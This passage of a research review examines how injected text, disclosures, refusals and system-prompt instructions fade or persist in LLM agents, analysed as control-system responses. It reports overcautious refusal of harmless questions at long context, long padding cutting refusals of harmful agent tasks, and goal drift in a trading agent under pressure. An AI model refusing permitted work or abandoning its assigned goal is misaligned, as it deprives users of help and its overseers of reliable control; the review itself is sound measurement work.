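With full history, the effects of very large doses seemed less durable than those of large ones. The strict rate was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Kaplanski traced about half of this dip to the timing of the first measurement. At 1,500 tokens the injected text is roughly 6,000 characters, longer than the measuring window, so the cluster recorded at the injection describes the injected text and not the model's response. The dip mostly disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, which gave rates of 53%, 46% and 46%. Retention ratios have the same problem, so Δ(1), the denominator, has to be computed from the agent's own output after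 the pulse and not from the pulse itself.

The content of the inserted text also mattered when its length was the same. At the highest doses, a single repeated text left 54% to 58% of runs outside their original cluster, compared with 74% to 79% for a series of different texts. Kaplanski suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. A simpler explanation is that 2,000 tokens of repeated text contain much less new material than 2,000 tokens of varied text.

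These results concern the subject and style of a text, so they don't transfer directly to persona or refusal. A loop could move from one cluster to another while the model kept the same persona and refused the same requests. The models are also small and all from OpenAI, including gpt-4.1-nano, which was used in the only replication. The outcome measures compare only the moment of injection with the last step, so they don't show the course of recovery in between. Kaplanski embedded every step and released the trajectories, so the missing points should be recoverable.

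### Overwriting the state or passing through the model

Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces the entire previous text, for example by paraphrasing it. Nearly every disturbed run switched clusters, whatever the dose, because the injection overwrote the model's output and so directly replaced the loop's next state.

To separate the two, Kaplanski showed the model the injected text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. Switching fell to between 12% and 32%. The gap in switching between overwriting and inserting was 60 to 80 percentage points in the replacing loops and 14 to 34 points in the appending loop, which keeps the earlier transcript either way.

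Overwriting sets the state directly and tests whether the agent returns from it, while inserting tests how strongly an input moves the state. A faulty summary that replaces the transcript is close to an overwrite, and an odd web page read once is closer to an insert. In the first-order example, an insert of size u moves the score by b·u, while an overwrite moves it by however much the experimenter chooses. Both changes then decay at the rate a, so an experimenter who confuses the two procedures will get b wrong even if the estimate of a is sound.

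### A disclosure that rises and recedes

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, measured how a model relates to a user who has confided in it, which is closer to persona. They divide disclosure into four levels, from public facts (D1) through preferences (D2) and personal meaning (D3) to emotional vulnerability (D4). A language model played the user. Its disclosures over the first seven turns were at levels D1, D1, D2, D2, D3, D3 and D4, and it then returned to D1 for four turns. In the control conversations, every message stayed at D1.

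They tested Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 42 simulated personas and three conversations for each. Three judge models scored the replies on 26 measures, among them agreement with the user, empathy, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and presenting itself as human. (The judges were three of the four models under test. Since they graded both conditions, a general bias toward their own replies should largely cancel.)

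At turn 7, 38 of the 104 combinations of model and measure differed from the control. At turn 11, after four shallow turns, 30 of those 38 differences were still detectable. Their median retention ratio was 0.58, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.41 and 0.67. A straight line fitted to all of them fell by 0.0102 per turn, from starting differences that averaged 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the model. By turn 11, the fitted difference was 38% of its starting value for Phi-4, 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 61% for Gemma and 78% for Qwen.

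Some decline would appear even if nothing faded, because Kwok and colleagues picked the 38 differences for being large at turn 7, and some were large partly by luck that wouldn't repeat at turn 8. To check, they picked the differences using half of the personas and measured the decline in the other half. All 100 estimates from repeated splits were negative, with a median of −0.0117 per turn, so the decline is real. The decline hardly changed when they left out conversations in which the simulated user had missed its intended level.

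In one conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, the user described having panic attacks while working on a project. Four turns later, the user mentioned having to find the grading rubric, and the model advised stopping "if searching starts another panic attack". In the matching control conversation, it gave only scheduling advice. Most people would say the model remembered the panic attacks, and perhaps that it was tactful. The measures can't distinguish sensible use of earlier information from drift in the model's manner, and sensible use probably accounts for some of the 58%.

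#### Why the ramp matters

An ideal pulse would be a single vulnerable message in an otherwise shallow conversation. Here the model had already read four messages at D2 or D3 before the one at D4. In a first-order system like the earlier example, those messages would not change the recovery profile, because every earlier contribution fades by the same factor. They would matter if the response had two equal parts, a fast one that keeps 30% of its size each turn and a slow one that keeps 95%. If D1 counts as no input and each further level adds one unit, 41% of the peak would remain four turns after a single D4 message. After the seven-turn ramp, 56% would remain, because the slow part builds up more than the fast part during the ramp. The ramp can therefore make a disturbance look more persistent than it is.

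The return to shallow messages may also have been incomplete. The simulated user saw the six most recent dialogue turns when writing each message, so its messages just after turn 7 could have carried over some of the earlier mood even when they disclosed nothing new.

Kwok and colleagues ran conversations with a true pulse, a single D4 message at one of the first six positions in an eight-turn conversation. They compared these conversations only with one another, and just 8 of 376 comparisons showed that the position mattered. A pulse that fades quickly should have a larger effect when it comes two turns before the end than when it comes seven turns before. So either a single vulnerable message had almost no effect at any position, or its effect barely faded. Comparing the same conversations with the all-shallow ones would help show which.

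Other comparisons suggest that each message has a small effect and that these effects add up. An eight-turn conversation with five turns at D4 differed from an all-shallow one in 85 of 416 comparisons. Reordering the same levels while keeping the peak in place rarely changed anything. Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated exposure matters more than any single moment, but they changed depth and duration together and can't separate the effects of these from that of recency.

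#### Why four turns cannot fix a decay law

The median retention of 0.58 after four turns is consistent with a straight-line decline, an exponential decay toward zero, or a decay toward a persistent offset of half the original effect.

| Turns after the peak | Straight line | Exponential | Exponential with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
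| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Within the four turns, the laws' predictions never differ by more than 0.09 of the original effect. For a starting difference of about 0.1, that is less than 0.01 on the behavioral measures, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the starting differences (their 95% intervals extend 0.011 to 0.015 either way). By turn 12, some laws predict a remaining effect and others predict none. The straight line that Kwok and colleagues fitted is a reasonable test of whether the effect declines, but it would cross zero after nine or ten turns and then change sign, so it can't stay accurate for long.

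### Errors that spread through a task

Disturbances seem to last longer when later work builds on them. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and introduced a single flaw, such as a false premise, altered data or an unsupported appeal to authority. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on each task with and without the flaw. From the flaw onward, a judge model and human annotators assessed each turn for correct information, progress on the task and valid reasoning.

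Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the final turn. This figure excludes effects confined to a single turn, so the share of all disturbances whose effects persisted is lower.

Some effects also started late, a delay engineers call dead time. When the flaw was a wrong or misattributed citation, 74% of the resulting failures appeared only after two or more further turns. For altered data, the share was 58%. The flaw stayed in the context but had no visible effect until a later step used it. By contrast, 94% of the failures caused by changed terminology appeared at once. An experimenter who stopped one turn after a bad citation would usually record no response, and a retention ratio based on that turn would be meaningless.

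The choice of output matters as much as the choice of turn. Flawed evidence lowered the rate of correct, validly reasoned solutions by an average of 21.7 percentage points, while the rate at which turns advanced the task fell by only 1.2 points. A researcher who tracked only progress would conclude that the disturbance had barely affected the agents.

Part of the 82.9% comes from the design of the tasks rather than from agents' failure to recover. Lyu and colleagues built each task so that later turns reuse earlier results, so a wrong value in turn 3 makes the answer in turn 4 wrong even if the agent's way of working hasn't changed. The final turn can also come soon after the effect begins, leaving little time for recovery. This may be why some flaws did more damage when they came late. Misleading advice about the method, for example, lowered final accuracy by 30.6 points when it came early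 in the task and by 37.3 points when it came near the end.

The main analysis doesn't subtract the rate at which two clean runs would differ. Lyu and colleagues set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, to reduce randomness, but they ran each condition three times because repeated runs can still vary. Comparing two clean runs would therefore also show some "failures", and some of those would persist. The study also measures correctness, which is a different output from persona, goal adherence or refusal. The result is still relevant to goal drift, because an agent that misreads its objective at one step may base later steps on that misreading.

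### Whether one refusal leads to another

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied refusals in conversations made up of consecutive harmful or sensitive questions. They tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. The models refused a question about 90% of the time if they had refused the previous one, but only 30% to 33% of the time if they had answered it.

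These two probabilities define a simple dynamic model. Let q₁ be the chance of refusing after a refusal, q₀ the chance of refusing after an answer, and p(t) the probability of a refusal at turn t. Then

p(t+1) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)·p(t).

This has the same form as the example at the start, with a constant added, and its pole is q₁ − q₀. Simhi and colleagues report the trace of the transition matrix, which equals the pole plus 1. Their traces of 1.57 and 1.59 for the two datasets give poles of 0.57 and 0.59, or a half-life of about 1.3 turns.

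Those poles could reflect the order of the questions, which Simhi and colleagues had sorted so that neighbors were similar. Even a model that ignored the conversation would tend to refuse two similar questions in a row. They therefore repeated the experiment with the questions shuffled, and also compared Llama's responses to the same question after a refusal and after an answer.

| Comparison | Pole, SORRY-Bench | Pole, Do-Not-Answer |
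|---|---|---|
| Similar questions in sequence, three models | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled questions, three models | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Same question after a refusal or an answer, Llama only | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The values are small both after shuffling and when the question is held fixed, which suggests that most of the 0.57 comes from the similarity of the questions. Simhi and colleagues interpret the drop after shuffling as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent topic, which could explain part of it. On this evidence, one earlier refusal raises the chance of another by perhaps 5 to 17 percentage points in one small model.

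Even this isn't a clean causal estimate, because the earlier refusals weren't random. The model had probably refused more harmful questions than it had answered, and it could still read the earlier question when it responded to the next one. Every conversation also opened with a sample exchange in which the assistant refuses, so no condition had a context free of refusals. The test for refusals searched for phrases as common as "don't" and "cannot", although a manual check across all the behaviors studied found an average error rate of only 6.5%.

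A single pole assumes that the last turn contains all the relevant history, so earlier refusals should add no information. In the sorted conversations, though, refusals two and three turns back were still followed by another refusal somewhat more often. The similarity of the questions may explain some of this too, but if the effect is real, the decay has a longer tail than one pole predicts.

A pulse experiment could separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the request that prompted it. The experimenter would copy a conversation just after a borderline request, write a refusal into one branch and a helpful answer into the other, and then ask both branches the same series of questions. Since the experimenter chooses the reply, the harmfulness of the request can't explain any difference between the branches. This would be an overwrite in Kaplanski's sense, so it would measure how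 long a refusal affects later answers, not what makes a model refuse in the first place.

### What fades and what stays

The headline figures are closer than they look. Lyu and colleagues count an effect as fully persistent if the evaluators can still see it, even if it has lost most of its size. Kwok and colleagues report both the share of differences that persisted and how much they shrank. In their data, 79% of differences persisted to turn 11, close to the 82.9% in the scientific tasks, but the median difference shrank by 42% over the same four turns.

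The clearest influence on persistence is whether the agent can still read the disturbance. When the dose was large enough, keeping the full history in Kaplanski's loops made a mostly temporary displacement last to the end in about half of the runs or more. The persona reminders in *ContextEcho* fit this pattern, since their effect on Claude Sonnet 5 survived more than 50 later messages. But an effect can weaken even while its source remains in the context. The conversations about panic attacks and portfolios were only eleven turns long, so the disclosure was probably still in the context when its influence declined. Newer text may have diluted the disclosure, or the model may have treated it as less relevant to a question about schedules.

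Relevance would also explain why the type of continuation matters. An altered data point has no effect until a later step uses it, and then the effect tends to persist. Simhi and colleagues found that refusals carried over to the next question, but this carryover nearly vanished when that question was about something else. A recovery profile therefore describes the response to a pulse under a particular continuation. Later turns that return to the disturbed subject can sustain an effect that would fade over unrelated turns, so the two continuations would give different poles for the same agent.

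None of these experiments cleanly separates the direct influence of the injected text from the influence of the agent's own later replies. To separate them, the experimenter could create a third branch by copying the disturbed branch some turns after the injection and deleting the injected text but keeping the agent's replies. If the behavior returned to the control level, the agent had been responding to the text itself. If the behavior stayed displaced, the agent's own replies would be enough to sustain the drift.

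## How fast does an early instruction lose its influence?

A language model produces each token by mixing information from the tokens before it, and a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each of them gets. The weights add up to one, so any weight given to new tokens in a conversation leaves less for the system prompt.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. To measure drift, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Across 200 conversations, the agent's adherence to its prompt fell markedly within eight rounds. The agent also began to follow the other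 copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

They then tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt, using one part of the smaller LLaMA2-7B and 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly flat while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. As Li and colleagues pointed out, this doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens would get a share of

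P / (P + t),

which falls smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They suggest that the agent's own words stay close to the prompt in the model's internal representation, while the user's words add something new. They support this with a theorem about a simplified model.

The study showed that drift and falling attention occur together, but not that one causes the other. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) still uses the attention explanation and divides it into dilution by less relevant history, the weakening of standing constraints, and interference from earlier errors.

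### Two prompts, one continuation

Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on, but not how much of the instruction is left in the result. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, x and x′, followed each with the same text c, and compared the model's hidden states (its activations at a given layer) at each distance t from the end of the prompt:

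Δ(t) = h(x′ then c, t) − h(x then c, t).

This is a very strict paired control. Both runs contain identical text after the prompt, so any remaining difference must come from the prompt.

The prompts were single sentences of about 30 tokens. Some pairs differed in one word, some in phrasing, some in language, and some were unrelated. Xiang used 100 pairs of each kind and took the continuations from Wikipedia. The part of the difference common to all continuations shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α), where a larger α means a faster decline.

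| Model | α, first layer, trained | α, last layer, untrained | α, last layer, trained | Growth in distance that halves the trace (last layer, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 2.9-fold |
| Pythia-1b | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 3.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 3.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 | 3.5-fold |

Beyond the first few layers, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in the trained models. In untrained networks with random weights, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5 beyond the first layer. Surprisingly, then, training made the trace fade faster.

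The size of the initial difference hardly affected its rate of decay. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences. In system identification terms, the input's size scaled the response without changing its shape, which makes the response easier to model. But the kind of difference mattered somewhat, since α was 0.59 for paraphrases.

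#### Direct and relayed influence

The prompt can affect a later hidden state directly, when the model attends to the prompt itself, or by relay, when the model attends to a later token whose hidden state already contains information from the prompt. The first layer has only the direct path, because later tokens contain no information from the prompt when they enter it. In that layer, α is close to 1 in most of the trained models, roughly as expected if the prompt's share of attention shrinks as 1/t.

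Relay explains why the trace lasts so long in untrained networks. In the last layer of untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 97% of the squared difference that remained late in the text, and the relayed part barely decayed. Training weakened relay within about the first billion tokens. By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so their separate decay rates no longer explain the total.

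To test whether dilution causes the decline, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens just enough to offset the 1/t shrinkage. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to the first tokens of the continuation lowered it only to 0.53. When Xiang tuned the boost separately for each part of the attention mechanism, the decay disappeared, but the model became much worse at predicting text. This is better causal evidence than the 2024 study had, but it concerns the trace in the hidden state, not whether the model obeys an instruction.

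#### What the theorem covers

Xiang also proved an upper bound on the difference at the final layer:

|Δ(t)| ≤ C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here L is the number of layers, P is the length of the longer prompt, and C depends on the model but not on t. Since 1/t eventually falls faster than any power of ln t grows, the difference approaches zero as t increases. So, for a given text after the prompt, the prompt's effect on the next token also approaches zero.

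The proof applies to models that normalize the input to each layer and attend to the whole context, not just a sliding window of recent tokens. It requires that attention scores are bounded, which this architecture guarantees, and that activations stay away from zero where the model normalizes them. Xiang checked the second condition on the measured texts but did not prove it for all texts.

The bound isn't useful for trained models at realistic lengths. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^D, where D is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, D is typically 17 or 18, so for a prompt of 26 tokens the threshold is around a billion tokens. Xiang acknowledges this and describes the exponents of trained models as measurements that the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts.

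The measurements are limited because the models have at most about 1.5 billion parameters, had no chat training, and processed human-written text. In a preliminary run on text the model had generated itself, α changed by no more than 0.1, which is reassuring.

The length of the prompt may matter more for agents. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, a 30-token prompt keeps 9% of its initial share after 300 further tokens, while a 3,000-token prompt keeps 91%. An agent's long system prompt would therefore probably start to lose influence much later than Xiang's short sentences did. It makes sense to measure distance from the prompt in multiples of the prompt's length.

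Xiang's continuous passages also have no turns, so they can't show whether the trace drops between replies, as attention did in the 2024 study. And a weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean weaker obedience, since a model might follow an instruction fully until the trace falls below some threshold. Experiments on goal drift have directly tested how token distance affects behavior.

### Why a power law has no half-life

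With α = 0.6, the trace halves each time the distance grows about 3.2-fold, because 3.2^(−0.6) is about 0.5. It therefore takes about 220 tokens to halve from its level at token 100, and about 2,200 tokens to halve from its level at token 1,000. An experimenter who fitted a first-order model to each stretch would get poles of 0.997 and 0.9997 per token, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed in between.

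An exponential fitted to the early tokens would badly underestimate the instruction's later influence. The table compares three curves, all scaled to 1 at token 100. The single exponential matches the power law at tokens 100 and 320.

| Tokens after the prompt | Power law, α = 0.6 | One exponential | Three exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 320 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
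| 3,200 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.0003 |

A real example of a short-window fit comes from Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write short poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model after a request to rate it, in place of the request to write it, and measured how much this changed the probability of each token. From token 10 to token 100, the average change followed

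0.0427·e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016,

where x is the token's position in the poem. This is an exponential with a half-life of 84 tokens and a small permanent offset. They chose this form on the assumption that each new token removes a constant fraction of the prompt's remaining influence. Under dilution, that fraction gets smaller as the text grows.

Their data can't show which assumption is right. The fitted curve halves only once over the whole window, and the 95% interval for the permanent offset runs from zero to more than a third of the starting difference. In a later run with what appears to be the same pair of prompts, the half-life was 33 tokens and the offset was about eleven times as large. Other wordings gave half-lives from 12 to 77 tokens. These fits describe how the influence fell over the first hundred tokens, but they don't reliably predict how much remains after a thousand.

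#### How well linear models can do

No LTI model of finite order can reproduce a power law exactly. The impulse response of such a model is a sum of exponentials, one for each pole, some perhaps multiplied by powers of t. The slowest one eventually dominates, so the response either falls exponentially or never dies out, whereas a decaying power law approaches zero more slowly than any decaying exponential.

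A few exponentials can approximate a power law over a limited range. *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet, 2008) gives a simple recipe in which each exponential covers one part of the range, and each additional one extends the range by a constant factor. The last column of the table uses this recipe with three exponentials, each ten times slower than the one before. It stays within about 10% of the power law from token 100 to token 10,000, then falls far below it because the sum has no slower exponential. Bochud and Challet had financial data in mind and worked with steeper power laws, but *An Efficient Exponential Sum Approximation of Power-Law Kernels* (2025) constructs similar sums for exponents between 0 and 1, again over a finite range.

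The number of exponentials needed depends on how far and how accurately the model has to predict. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, E and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many internal states a linear system needs to match a power-law memory over all time. The estimate rises exponentially as the decay gets slower, and it covers only tails that fall faster than 1/t, which excludes t^(−0.6). But three states may be enough for an agent that runs for at most 10,000 tokens, provided the experimenter doesn't use the model beyond that point.

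Extrapolating the power law is risky too. Xiang measured no model beyond about 2,000 tokens, so the last rows of the table are well outside the measured range. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decline had already slowed over the last doubling of distance, with a local exponent between 0.23 and 0.57, depending on the layer. Xiang ruled out three explanations and traced the slowdown in the first layer to an oscillation in how attention depends on distance.

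The text that follows the prompt also affects how fast the prompt loses influence. When Xiang put the sentences of the Wikipedia text in random order, α in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b fell by 0.09 to 0.18. Perhaps a coherent passage gives the model more relevant recent text to attend to, so the prompt loses influence sooner, but Xiang didn't test this.

Spacing measurements by a roughly constant ratio, for instance at 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, works better than spacing them evenly. Evenly spaced measurements would fall mostly in the late part of the curve, where little changes, with very few in the early part.

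### How text can carry an instruction

Xiang's shared continuation removes one of the main ways an early instruction can keep its influence. In real use, the prompt shapes the agent's first reply, which stays in the context, and later replies build on it, so the agent may keep behaving as instructed even when the instruction itself has almost no direct effect.

Xiang let small models write freely after each prompt and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts a model had been given from a short stretch of its output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing.

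In the hidden states, however, the effect of the prompt's language faded at nearly the same rate as the effect of a single changed word when the same text followed both prompts, with an α of 0.65 against 0.69 in the last layer of Pythia-160m. The language therefore probably persisted through the generated text, since a French prompt makes the first generated words French, and a model given French text tends to continue in French.

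The influence doesn't always last. For each prompt scene, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 runs switched language at some point, mostly to Chinese. These switches were sudden, which an average over runs would hide. The experiment used only three scenes, so the accuracies are rough.

A persona may resemble language in this respect. A cheerful tone is visible in every reply, and each cheerful reply is an example for the next. A rule such as "ask before deleting files" doesn't affect the text until the agent considers deleting something, perhaps 50,000 tokens later. If a persona does reinforce itself this way, rules that rarely apply depend far more on the direct influence of the system prompt than a persona does, and tests of persona would underestimate how much those rules have weakened. None of these studies tested this.

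The same mechanism can also work against the system prompt. In the 2024 conversations, the other speaker's messages were full of examples of following its own instruction, and the agent gradually adopted that instruction. An agent that drifts once also leaves its drifted replies in the context, where they can act as examples.

Xiang's theorem doesn't exclude a lasting influence that bypasses the text, either. It limits the prompt's direct effect on each next token, but these limits sum to infinity over all later tokens, so many tiny effects could in principle add up.

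An early instruction can influence an agent directly or through the text the agent wrote while following it. To separate these two routes, an experimenter could run the agent under prompts A and B, save both transcripts, and test copies of the agent on all four combinations of prompt and transcript. If the copies behave according to the transcript regardless of the prompt, the influence is coming through the transcript. Repeating the test at several distances from the prompt would give separate decay curves for the prompt and the transcript.

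### What boosting attention gained and cost

If a prompt fades because it gets too little attention, an obvious remedy is to give it more. Li, Liu and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. They compared methods at settings that caused the same drop in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse in later rounds, though repetition used much of the context.

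Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant to the attention scores of the instruction tokens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rate rose from 69% to 88% when the instruction was to express an emotion, and from 86% to 92.5% on persona tasks, though the persona gain is barely larger than the uncertainty. Too strong a boost can make the model ignore the user's question. With a rival method at a high setting, a model instructed to be sad responded to "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness without mentioning art.

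Xiang compared a constant boost with one that grows with the logarithm of the distance. If attention is otherwise even, a constant boost has the same effect as making the prompt longer by a fixed factor, so it delays dilution but doesn't stop it. The logarithmic boost slows the rate of decay. In Pythia-160m, a half-strength logarithmic boost lowered α in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.48 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.6%. At full strength, perplexity rose by 16%.

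The boost sometimes had a large effect on behavior. When the system prompt said to answer only in French, it raised the share of long outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that stayed entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the larger model also talked about its instruction more often. It did so in the second half of 56% to 69% of outputs, up from 19%, partly because the test forced it to keep writing after its story had ended.

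Without a boost, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. The stronger logarithmic boost raised this to 91%, and a constant boost of the same average strength raised it to 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

These gains don't show that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention also strengthens an instruction in the first reply, before later turns can dilute it. Guardieiro and colleagues tested only first replies. The logarithmic boost didn't clearly beat the constant one in long outputs, as it should have if the shape of the decay were the main problem. Someone without access to the model's internals can only restate the instruction as a reminder.

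## What happens over long conversations and under sustained pressure?

Measuring a step response requires an input that stays constant once switched on, a record long enough for the output to settle, and a control run without the input. Few experiments on long conversations have all three.

The control is especially important because length is itself an input in every long conversation. If an agent gives way after 50 turns of argument, it could be responding to the argument or to the amount of text. Researchers can distinguish the two only by also running a conversation of the same length without the argument.

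### Personas over a hundred turns

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran dialogues of 102 turns. The user's messages came from fixed lists. Persona-directed dialogues used interview questions, such as "What is your favorite book or author?", and goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real users had sent to language models, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The model's replies could not change the next message, so the input was about as close to constant as a conversation allows. By contrast, in the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, two models talked to each other, so the other model's influence grew with the length of the conversation.

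A judge model scored the replies for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character. In goal-oriented dialogues, the scores were significantly below their starting level from turn 7 on. In persona-directed dialogues, they fell significantly only in the final turns. The gap between the two types of dialogue remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues plotted the scores against tokens instead of turns.

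Some of that gap probably comes from the questions the models were asked. A model playing a vampire has less chance to show the character when asked for a shortbread recipe than when asked about the vampire's childhood. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore also put the same test questions to the models in both types of dialogue, cutting each dialogue at ten points about 11 turns apart and adding the questions after each cut. Answers about the character's own life and expertise got worse in both types, with no significant difference between them. On a personality questionnaire, however, the models moved closer to their default profile in the goal-oriented dialogues. The type of dialogue therefore seems to affect the persona, but less than the scores within the dialogues suggest.

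Each model also went through the same dialogues without a persona, as a control for length. As the dialogues continued, the answers given in character became more like the control answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find sets of words that distinguish the two kinds of answers, such as "Magnificent" for Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the hunter Gaston. By the last turn, the program found 41% fewer of these patterns than at the start (95% interval 37% to 46%), so the models had moved toward their default behavior without reaching it. Larger models lost less of their persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

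This looks like an early instruction fading. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that later text dilutes the instruction, though they didn't test this. Because behavior returns to the default, the experimenter can expect the difference from the control to end at zero once the persona is gone, even if the control itself has changed as the conversation grew longer.

### Length can raise or lower refusals

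In the same dialogues, the models' refusal rates changed even though nobody was pressuring them. At the start, models in character answered unsafe questions more often than models without a persona. By the next measurement, about 11 turns in, they refused significantly more of these questions, and their refusal rate stayed above its starting level from then on, probably because the persona was fading and the model's usual caution was returning. Refusals of harmless questions rose in persona-directed dialogues but fell in goal-oriented ones.

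*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length more strictly by adding filler to harmful tasks for agents with tools. With 200,000 random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%, although Hadeliya and colleagues elsewhere describe the fall as a halving. GPT-5's refusal rate was consistently high.

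Fewer refusals didn't always mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, so the agent had largely stopped working. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may also have little to do with safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a Claude Haiku model declined to answer 89.6% of harmless questions with a false premise when the context was 128,000 tokens, compared with none at 2,000 tokens.

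These experiments add all the padding at once, so they compare contexts of different lengths and don't track a conversation over time. They do show that experimenters can't subtract a standard correction for length from the results of a pressure experiment and need a separate control for each model.

### A trading agent under pressure

Work on goals starts with a trading simulation in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), where a language model managed a fund's stocks, with one step per financial quarter. The system prompt gave it a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks made it impossible to do both. Over 30 steps, the agent received critical news articles, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and distracting requests from colleagues. None of these directly told it to change its goal.

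The drift score compares the agent with a control run without pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, then

D = φ(control) − φ(pressure), or zero if this is negative.

An agent that invests 60% of its budget according to its goal under pressure and 80% without it has a score of 0.2.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models ended with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift nearly disappeared with a stronger prompt, which added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the alternative. The control runs always used the stronger prompt, so the scores for the weaker prompt combine the effects of pressure and wording. Separating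 them would require a control with the weaker prompt.

#### Why the curve is hard to read as a step response

The pressure in this simulation varied. The software drew articles and emails at random from a large collection, and once an agent had drifted, the software also showed it articles that praised the new direction. The agent's input therefore depended on its earlier output, so a persistent shift reflects both the agent and an environment that rewarded drift.

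The score is also cumulative, which makes sudden changes look gradual. Suppose an agent has the same budget at every step, follows its goal perfectly for ten steps, and then abandons it completely. Its score is 0.09 after step 11, 0.50 after step 20 and 0.67 after step 30. An experimenter who fitted a first-order model to these scores would find a slow response, even though the agent changed in a single step.

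Setting negative differences to zero before averaging also biases the score upward. If the differences between the control and pressure runs are due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is about 0.04 instead of zero. An error of that size matters for claims about slight drift, though hardly for a score of 0.9.

#### What the ablations removed

Arike and colleagues found more drift when the agent had to switch goals. The system prompt told it to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and to minimize emissions from then on. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 steps, and the agent had to notice for itself when that phase ended. The researchers then scored the next ten steps on what the agent bought and what it failed to sell.

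The longer an agent had pursued profit, the less completely it switched. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

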